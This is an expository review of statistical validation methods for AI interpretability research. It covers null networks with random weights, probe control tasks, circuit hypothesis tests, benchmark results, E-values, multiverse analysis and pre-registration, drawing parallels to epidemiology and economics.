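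*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives Lipsitch's two conditions for a valid control. A placebo outcome must have no causal link to the treatment, and it must share the sources of bias that affect the real outcome. A placebo outcome that meets both conditions reveals differences between the treated and untreated groups that would also distort the main result. A placebo treatment must have no causal link to the outcome, and it reveals characteristics that influence the outcome and tend to accompany treatments of that kind. Both types of placebo can also detect biased selection of participants or measurement error if the placebo analysis shares the problem.

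Neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive. *Negative controls* warns that a failure may come from a flaw that affects only the placebo analysis, and that two biases may cancel out and produce a pass. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe add that a placebo test is informative only if it fails more often when the study's assumptions are wrong than when they are right. Suppose a test fails 5 per cent of the time when the assumptions hold and 80 per cent of the time when they don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that the assumptions hold by 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75. If the test fails only 10 per cent of the time when the assumptions don't hold, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

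### Random weights and arbitrary labels

Interpretability researchers can create a case with no learned mechanism by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. Some popular kinds of map looked much the same with random weights, so they could not have depended much on what the classifier had learned. Other kinds changed substantially and passed the test.

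A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word.

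A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a complex probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on arbitrary labels, while a simple probe scores 96 and 71 per cent. The simple probe has a selectivity of 25 points, compared with 5 for the complex one, so its result is better evidence about the network despite its slightly lower accuracy on parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were generally more selective than multi-layer ones.

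In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained transformers. One reason may be that text is itself structured. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so the network can have a feature that is active only on the word "bank", which is easy to label. A good interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

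### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the large number of tests, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in November 2026, argues that interpretability has similar false findings, but that correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest of them. Other findings are far better than chance but no better than what the same method would produce on a random network.

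The paper's broader position is that an explanation is a statistical estimate. The researcher chooses which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations to permit, and how to measure error, then selects the explanation with the lowest average error. Like other estimates, the result needs a margin of error. It also needs a comparison with a null hypothesis, and random networks provide one:

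1. Run the method on the real network and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Run the same method on B null networks, which lack the mechanism in question.
3. Count the null networks that score at least as well as the real one, and call this number k.
4. Compute p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 99 null networks match or beat the real one, p is (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. The added 1 counts the real network. If the real network were another random network, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 5 per cent chance of finishing in the top five. Twenty null networks are enough for a p below 0.05 if none matches or beats the real one, since 1/21 is 0.048.

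The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null networks each. The first used average activations from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights. Probes on the later layers came closer.

The second probe predicted parts of speech, also in BERT. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

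The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Here the null networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) but had random weights in all later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the activations after all the random layers explained about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than this, so the probe passed the test there.

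These results undermine the common inference that a probe's high accuracy shows what a network has computed. They do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Words such as "awful" reveal much of a review's sentiment, and these words can still be identified from a random network's activations.

### Choosing what to randomise

A placebo outcome works as a test because the true effect on it is known to be zero. A random network has no learned mechanism, but its activations still contain information. It is therefore a valid placebo for testing whether training produced a mechanism, but a poor one for claims about whether the activations contain information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build a null, and a probe can pass against one and fail against another.

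| Null | What it preserves | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input text | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the embeddings contain | Trained layers preserve or add more than random ones |
| Random rotation of the activations | Everything a linear probe can read | The property favours individual neurons over arbitrary directions |
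| Shuffled labels | The trained network's activations | The labels have a real relationship with the activations |

The choice matters for the geography probe. With random weights throughout, the embeddings would contain no geographical knowledge, so even the trained model's embeddings should beat the null easily. Keeping the trained embeddings is a stricter test of the later layers, but passing it doesn't show that those layers compute anything about geography, because random layers damage the information they receive. Layers that passed the embeddings along unchanged would keep the figure at 45 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the null. A claim that the layers add geographical knowledge also needs a comparison with the embeddings.

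Random rotation has no effect on a linear probe. If the probe computes w · h from an activation vector h, and R is the rotation, then a probe with weights Rw computes the same number from the rotated vector:

(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

Every null would tie with the real network, giving a p-value of 1 even for a genuine finding. Rotation is more useful for claims about single neurons. Suppose one neuron is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and a second neuron takes the same two values at random. The first neuron has a correlation of 1 with sentiment. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees mixes them equally, and each new coordinate has a correlation of only 0.71 with sentiment. This drop shows that sentiment belongs to a particular neuron in this network.

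Nulls must also meet Lipsitch's second condition by sharing the sources of bias. Random weights may produce activations with a different scale or spread from trained ones. A method might then score badly on the null networks for that reason rather than because the mechanism is missing, and a better score on the trained network would mean little. Very small untrained networks can fail the first condition, since some that Méloux and colleagues studied computed a logic gate correctly by chance.

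Building nulls is nevertheless far easier in interpretability than in epidemiology. Bots and colleagues describe a method that estimates the typical size of a study's bias from many negative controls. Its first two applications used 37 and 67 controls, and the researchers had to screen each one by hand for evidence that it was unrelated to the outcome. In interpretability, randomising a network takes a few lines of code, and some nulls need at most one extra forward pass. Nulls take more computation when the method itself involves training. For example, testing an autoencoder against 20 random networks means training 20 more autoencoders.

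### Random circuits

A claim about a circuit needs a different null, because the question is usually whether these components matter more than others in the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compares published circuits with random ones and also applies three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
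- Independence: after the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one, which the researchers simulated by adding random paths to the circuit.

Two of the six circuits came from programs compiled with Tracr, and the other four came from trained transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, the docstring circuit predicts variable names in Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year.

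| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of a given token | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

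The failures are more informative than the passes, because a circuit can pass when the test is too weak to detect a violation. The researchers did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations. The minimality failures were substantial: about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

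All four circuits from trained models did much better in tests against random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits with 30 per cent. These results are less impressive than they sound, because even a large random circuit can easily omit a connection the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it includes them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Beating random circuits therefore rules out luck but doesn't show whether a better circuit exists. Circuits for other tasks can be harder to beat, as they were in Li and Subramani's experiments.

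The same study compared the damage from ablating each circuit with that from ablating a random circuit of the same size. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any connection in the model, the docstring circuit failed this comparison. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing everything with corrupted values did less damage than replacing the circuit alone, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found the corrupted-value result on the indirect-object task.

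### Checking methods against known circuits

LaLonde's study of job training was a known-answer test in which a randomised trial supplied the answer. In interpretability, models compiled with Tracr can supply the answer, although they mostly lack the interactions found in trained models. InterpBench provides models trained to implement a chosen circuit. A researcher can also compute the exact effect of every connection in an ordinary model and use the results to check a faster approximation.

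Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined several such checks in a benchmark, *MIB*. For the indirect-object task, they followed the InterpBench approach and trained a model with a known circuit. They scored each search method by the chance that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5.

In ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, "MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network. It then averages the distance from perfect faithfulness, which is 1, across that range of sizes, so the best score is 0. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 at every size up to half of the network and 1 at larger sizes, the method scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It would also score 0.2 if the smaller circuits had a faithfulness of 1.4 instead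 of 0.6.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect object (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, indirect object (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, averaged over steps in the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
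| The same, averaged over steps in the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Exact patching did worst on the known circuit, even though the other methods were designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Having too few examples doesn't seem to fully explain the result on the known circuit. Noise would normally pull a score towards 0.5, but exact patching scored 0.28, so it tended to rank the circuit's connections below the others.

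Exact patching correctly measures the effect of one connection on the tested prompts, but it does not establish which set of connections works best together. An approximation can therefore misestimate individual effects and still find better circuits than exact patching does. A study that validates an approximation against exact patching should report how well the individual effects agree and test the resulting circuits separately.

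### Results on the MIB benchmark

In November 2025, the benchmark's organisers reported the results of a public competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team resampled the training data and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. This filter, combined with other changes to how the team selected connections, matched or slightly improved on the best earlier scores for the indirect-object task in three of the four models. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, the combined method scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching.

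Another team averaged the scores of several methods. Its circuits did best on the benchmark's other measure, average faithfulness, for which higher is better. In GPT-2 small, they scored 2.43 on the indirect-object task, up from 1.85 for the standard method that averages over steps in the input. An average above 1 means that the circuits tend to favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that work against that answer. Such circuits help identify what improves performance, but they don't accurately describe the whole computation. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

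A second part of the benchmark tests methods for locating a variable, such as the continent of a city mentioned in the prompt. A method scores well if swapping the supposed variable between two runs changes the answer as predicted. For the continent variable in Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), DAS succeeded in 75 per cent of cases on average across layers. Selected neurons scored 66 per cent, selected autoencoder features 64 per cent, and swapping the whole activation 48 per cent. DAS has an advantage because it uses the hypothesis to learn its directions. But the neurons and autoencoder features went through the same selection procedure, and the features generally did no better than the neurons.

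Low scores are harder to interpret, because nobody built these models to contain the variables. For the digit carried in two-digit addition, DAS scored 31 per cent in Gemma-2, which is about chance level. The method may have missed the variable, or the model may add without carrying. LaLonde did not have this difficulty, because the trial had established an effect that the other methods should have found.

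High scores can also be misleading. In the competition, one team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised its average score for the continent variable in Llama-3.1 from 75 to about 84 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that the method may have learned the variable itself rather than found it in the model, and call for more controls. An obvious control would be to test the method on networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues had already shown that flexible mappings could score 100 per cent on the indirect-object task in such language models.

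The benchmark's tests of methods for locating variables also exclude prompts that the model answers incorrectly. A high score on these tests is therefore not evidence that a method can explain a model's mistakes, which are often what a safety researcher most wants to understand.

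## Sensitivity analysis

A method can pass placebo and known-answer tests and still give results that depend on a doubtful assumption or an arbitrary setting. Researchers check for this with sensitivity analysis, which can mean either calculating how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result, or repeating the analysis with different methodological choices to see how much the result changes. The epidemiological guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* discusses both under one heading. Interpretability researchers need to distinguish them, because bounds on confounding are not useful for experiments on activations, while the results of those experiments often depend heavily on methodological choices.

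### Smoking and the hidden gene

In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by working out how strong such a cause would have to be. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a gene multiplies the risk of cancer by g, and that a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry it. The ratio between the two groups' risks is then

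RR = (1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀)

This ratio cannot exceed either g or p₁/p₀. To produce a ratio of 9, the gene would have to raise the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10 per cent of non-smokers carried it, at least 90 per cent of smokers would have to carry it too, and 90 per cent would be enough only if nobody without the gene developed lung cancer. If 12 per cent of non-smokers carried it, the gene could not produce a ratio of 9, however much it raised the risk. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits this argument with defeating Fisher's hypothesis.

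Paul Rosenbaum developed a version of sensitivity analysis for studies that match treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics. As *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) explains, his bounds let the odds of treatment differ within a matched set by at most a factor of Γ (gamma), where Γ = 1 means no hidden bias.

Suppose a study matches smokers with non-smokers and finds 100 pairs in which exactly one person developed cancer. In 75 of these pairs, that person was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and there were no hidden bias, we would expect about 50. With Γ = 3, hidden bias could give the person with cancer up to a three-in-four chance of being the smoker, so we would expect up to 75 even if smoking had no effect. Hidden bias of that size could therefore explain the whole result. Rosenbaum also used this reasoning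 to compare study designs, preferring those that would need more hidden bias before "no effect" became plausible.

### The E-value

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) reduces the analysis to a single number. Its main example is a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants fed only breast milk (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7). The study adjusted for income, education and other characteristics but not for whether the mother smoked.

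Two risk ratios describe such a confounder. RR_UD is the largest factor by which it raises the risk of the outcome, and RR_EU is the largest factor by which it is more common in one treatment group than in the other. Together, they can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

B = (RR_UD × RR_EU) / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. The true risk ratio would still be at least 3.9 ÷ 1.6 = 2.4.

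The E-value is the value that both risk ratios would need to have, if they were equal, to explain away the whole association. Setting both to E and B to the observed ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, with the solution

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the formula-fed infants, the E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) ≈ 7.26. Cornfield's conditions require only that each risk ratio be at least 3.9, so the newer bound is stricter. The lower end of the confidence interval, 1.8, has an E-value of 3.0.

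E-values and p-values can rank findings differently. Breastfeeding was associated with a 20 per cent lower risk of childhood leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. The association between breastfeeding and ovarian cancer in mothers had a higher p-value, 0.006, but also a higher E-value, 3.4. The leukaemia result was less likely to be a chance finding, but a weaker confounder could explain it away.

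The interpretation of an E-value also depends on what researchers have already adjusted for. A value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for income, wealth and occupation than in one that adjusted only for college education. E-values do not account for measurement error or biased selection of participants.

### Why an ablation has no E-value

VanderWeele and Ding proposed the E-value for observational studies. An ablation is an intervention, which Miller and colleagues write as M(x | do(a = ã)), the output of model M on prompt x when the researcher sets activation a to the value ã. The normal run and the ablated run share the same prompt and weights, so no background characteristic is more common in one than in the other. RR_EU is therefore 1, and the formula for the bias becomes

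B = (RR_UD × 1) / (RR_UD + 1 − 1) = 1

The observed ratio is already the true one for those prompts, however strongly other variables affect the output.

A researcher could still put the result of an ablation into the E-value formula, but the output would be misleading. Suppose an ablation raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 10 to 39 per cent. The risk ratio is 3.9 and the formula gives 7.26, which wrongly implies that a strong enough confounder could overturn the result. If another ablation raises the share from 50 to 51 per cent, the formula gives 1.16. This would make the finding seem extremely fragile, although the measurement is just as exact for the tested prompts as the first one. Either number would also distract from real uncertainties, such as whether the prompts are representative and whether the replacement value suits the question.

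E-values are still useful for comparing finished models. If models trained with a certain method refuse harmful requests twice as often as other models, the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. Readers can consider whether an unrecorded difference, such as the developers' choice of data, might be that strongly related to both the method and refusals. With only a few models to compare, the confidence interval would probably include a ratio of 1 (no difference), which would make the E-value for the interval 1.

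### Varying the analyst's choices

In 1983, Edward Leamer criticized econometrics because its estimates depended on researchers' choices. He showed that estimates of how executions affect murder ranged from a large deterrent effect to an increase in murders, depending on which control variables a researcher considered essential.

Psychologists later made such checks more systematic. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn argued that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data allows researchers to present almost anything as statistically significant. In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues responded with multiverse analysis, which reports the results of every defensible combination of choices. Five choices with three options each produce 3⁵ = 243 combinations, called specifications. A specification curve arranges their results in order and shows which options produced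 each one.

In a many-analyst study, different teams make the analysis choices independently. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

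This kind of sensitivity analysis transfers well to interpretability, where researchers also choose the intervention, the prompts and the score. They can rerun an experiment with other choices much more easily than an epidemiologist can collect new data.

### Faithfulness scores for one circuit

Miller and colleagues ran an early check of this kind on the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained their score of 87 per cent by replacing the activations of whole components with their mean values, except at the token positions that belonged to the circuit.

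Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With the circuit's token positions spared as before, the median rose well above 100 per cent, even though Miller and colleagues thought this test best represented the original hypothesis. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did using values from other sentences instead of means. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

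Scores varied between individual prompts even when the method stayed the same. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues point out that scores above 100 per cent or below zero would have made the original researchers less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different connections.

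Makou and colleagues found an even larger difference in their copying experiments. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit uses at least one of them. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search selected.

### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many choices at once and measured how often the conclusion changed. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. If two competent analysts would describe the same model's mechanism differently, a circuit is poor evidence for such a document.

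The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. It varied the objective of the circuit search, the ablation method, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the form of the prompts, and the random seed used to select them. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan in advance. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

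A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominated and how many components were involved, such as "late layers, sparse". The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give statement c. If six of ten specifications give one statement and four give another, F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.53, which means that 24 of the 45 possible pairs give different statements.

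| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41 per cent of the specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28 per cent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale proposed accepting a statement in official documentation only if a large majority of specifications support it. The most common statement was far below even the most lenient standard in the study, which was 80 per cent.

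### How circuit size affects the flip rate

The table shows that much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the model. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections received the same statement, which was almost certainly "early layers, distributed". A random circuit of that size always receives a single statement too, because it includes connections to every head and MLP. This statement therefore reveals little about how the model performs the task. It may not contradict "late layers, sparse", since a model's ten most important connections can be in its late layers even if most of a much larger circuit is elsewhere.

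The 27 per cent figure is more informative, but it combines two different groups. Circuits with at least 5,000 connections never disagreed with others of the same size. For smaller circuits, Mahale's results imply a flip rate of about 45 per cent among pairs of equal size, and most of those pairs are circuits with just ten connections each.

Circuit size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. Across all sizes, discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than random ones (73.2 per cent against 67.7 per cent). When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, discovered circuits had the lower rate (27.5 per cent against 42.3 per cent). They were more stable at every size from 10 to 200 connections. Random circuits were more stable between 500 and 2,000 connections, but mainly because they included nearly every component and so received the same label. Mahale therefore does not claim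 that circuit discovery is no better than chance.

### Which specifications counted

The threshold removed 52 per cent of the specifications. It kept nearly all of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, but only 22 per cent of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 77 per cent of the pairs behind the 59.4 per cent flip rate for a fixed metric, and the rate mostly describes how that one metric behaves.

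Mahale also had to choose how to turn circuits into statements. Different boundaries between the size categories gave flip rates from 70 to 77 per cent, so the exact boundaries mattered little. The use of categories matters more, because two nearly identical circuits could receive opposite labels if one has 11 early components and 10 late ones and the other has 10 and 11. However, even the simplest statement Mahale tested, which had only two possible versions, changed in 39.5 per cent of pairs.

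A stronger objection is that circuits can look different but do the same computation, as Makou and colleagues found. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. The pairs agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but two circuits that are each right about half the time would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.015, so Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

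That conclusion is correct for this set of circuits, but many of them performed the task badly. Average accuracy was only 51 per cent at the least accurate circuit size, which is about as good as guessing if a correct answer means preferring the right name to the other name. The circuits in Makou and colleagues' largest model were far more accurate. Two circuits that both fail at a task are not competing explanations of how the model succeeds, and a competent analyst would probably reject both. Publication may make each option in the study defensible, but not every combination of them.

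The study covers one model and one task, so 73 per cent is not an estimate for circuit research in general. But it shows that an analyst using this software could support contradictory statements about GPT-2 small using only published options.

### Fragile results or different questions

A high flip rate can mean that a result is fragile or that the specifications estimate different quantities. Many of Mahale's choices change the estimand, so varying them is not sensitivity analysis in the FDA's sense. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency should give the highest scores to different circuits when a model has backup components.

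Miller and colleagues describe a case in which search methods appeared unreliable only because of such a mismatch. In one small model compiled with Tracr, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but replacing its value with one from another input leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so when they tested search methods that replaced values with those from other inputs, the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues removed such connections from the answer key, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

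Mahale's results suggest that much of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. The metric, which clearly changes the question, had more influence than any other single choice, while the random seed, which only changes the sample of prompts, had almost none. But fixing one choice at a time cannot separate this explanation from fragility, because all the other choices still vary. A better test would fix the metric, ablation method, type of prompt and circuit size together, and vary only how the researcher estimates the answer. Some fragility would probably remain, since Li and Subramani found that two approximations to the same kind of effect often selected different circuits.

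Even with this distinction, a statement such as "the model does this in its early layers" is still incomplete, because it omits the question the analyst asked. Researchers should state the estimand, vary the choices that preserve it, and report results for other estimands separately. A single agreement percentage is also easy to manipulate. If six of ten specifications agree, adding ten near-copies of those six raises agreement from 60 to 80 per cent, which would meet Mahale's most lenient standard. Analysts would therefore also need to justify their list of specifications.

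### Two explanations of the same networks

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two teams reached conflicting conclusions about the same kind of network. The networks learned to take two permutations (reorderings) of five items and output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes permutations as matrices. In their account, a network combines two permutations by converting them into matrices and multiplying the matrices.

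Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found that neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move item 1 to position 5. Enough facts of this kind identify the answer. They supported this account with interventions such as reversing the sign of one of the two inputs to the neurons, which reduced accuracy to zero, and reversing both, which left it at 100 per cent, as they had predicted.

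In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the two earlier teams had each noticed a real property of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in the first account rearrange a small set of vectors that the network has learned, and this rearrangement also produces the cosets in the second. Wu and colleagues then repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe. The results had the same direction as before, so the interventions had provided only weak support for that account.

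Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. With their own explanation, they proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks, although they acknowledge that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

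Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on inconsistent methods and call for shared auditing standards. Wu and colleagues' account suggests instead that the two teams described the same networks incompletely. A multiverse analysis would probably not have resolved the conflict, because it varies the settings of an analysis and neither team had considered the fuller explanation. The attempt to prove accuracy was more useful, since its failures also showed Wu and colleagues that many of the networks did not fit their own explanation.

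## Pre-registration and fresh data

A multiverse analysis shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. Pre-registration addresses the same problem by having researchers publish their choices before they see any results. Medicine adopted the practice first. The US registry of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, as Vaccaro notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013.

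### What researchers commit to

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, distinguish basic registration from a pre-analysis plan. A basic registration may do little more than announce that a study will take place. In a pre-analysis plan, researchers state which hypotheses they will test and how, including the outcome variables, the regressions and the rules for cleaning the data.

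A pre-analysis plan is most useful when researchers have one data set and many ways to analyse it. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines a dishonest economist who can examine 100 outcomes of an experiment that had no effect. At the 5 per cent level, about five outcomes will look significant by chance, and the economist can publish only those. A plan prevents this if it names the outcomes in advance and the economist has to report them all.

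Honest researchers can make a similar mistake. In 2013, Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher runs only one analysis but chooses it after looking at the data. Different data would have led to a different analysis, so the true risk of a false alarm is higher than 5 per cent. Researchers can also form a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as a prediction. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that this makes people overconfident in the finding, whether or not the researchers intended it.

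### Evidence from economics

Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. A statistic above 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If researchers keep adjusting their analyses until the results are significant, too many statistics will fall just above 1.96 and too few just below it.

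| | Registered trials compared with unregistered ones | Registered trials with a plan compared with those without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results near the line that fall above it | About 2 points lower, not statistically significant | About 10 points lower |
| How many times likelier a significant result was to be published | 1.65 against 1.67 | 1.38 against 2.09 |

Trials with a detailed plan showed fewer signs of selective reporting, but registration alone made no clear difference. This counts against the claim in *In Praise of Moderation* that economists can usually get the main benefits of a plan by filling in the fields of the association's registry.

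Researchers decided for themselves whether to write a plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to write one and less likely to search for significant results. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as the journal and the authors' universities, but this cannot rule out confounding. They also counted a trial as registered if its registry entry appeared before the trial ended. Only 29 articles described trials registered before they began, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of registering that early.

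### Screening 144 heads

The same arithmetic applies to a search through a network. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and tests its effect at the 5 per cent level. If no head mattered, about seven (144 × 0.05) would still appear significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or more than 99.9 per cent.

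The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 144 heads, the p-value threshold for each head is 0.05 ÷ 144 = 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent.

False-discovery corrections are more lenient, because they limit the expected share of false alarms among the heads that pass. In Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's version, the researcher ranks the heads from smallest p-value to largest and finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no higher than 0.05 × k/144. All heads up to that rank pass. If 20 heads pass, the twentieth can have a p-value as high as 0.0069, which is 20 times the Bonferroni limit.

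*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports uncorrected tests on a version of BERT with random weights. The tests checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer's activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Several correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level, but according to the paper they would probably not survive either correction.

Researchers can also test the selected heads on new prompts. If seven heads passed by chance, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing again, so on average 0.35 of them would. Economists can similarly explore one part of their data and test on the rest, as a World Bank blog post explains, but testing on half of a sample raises the standard error by about 41 per cent (a factor of √2). Interpretability researchers who can generate more prompts can avoid this loss of precision.

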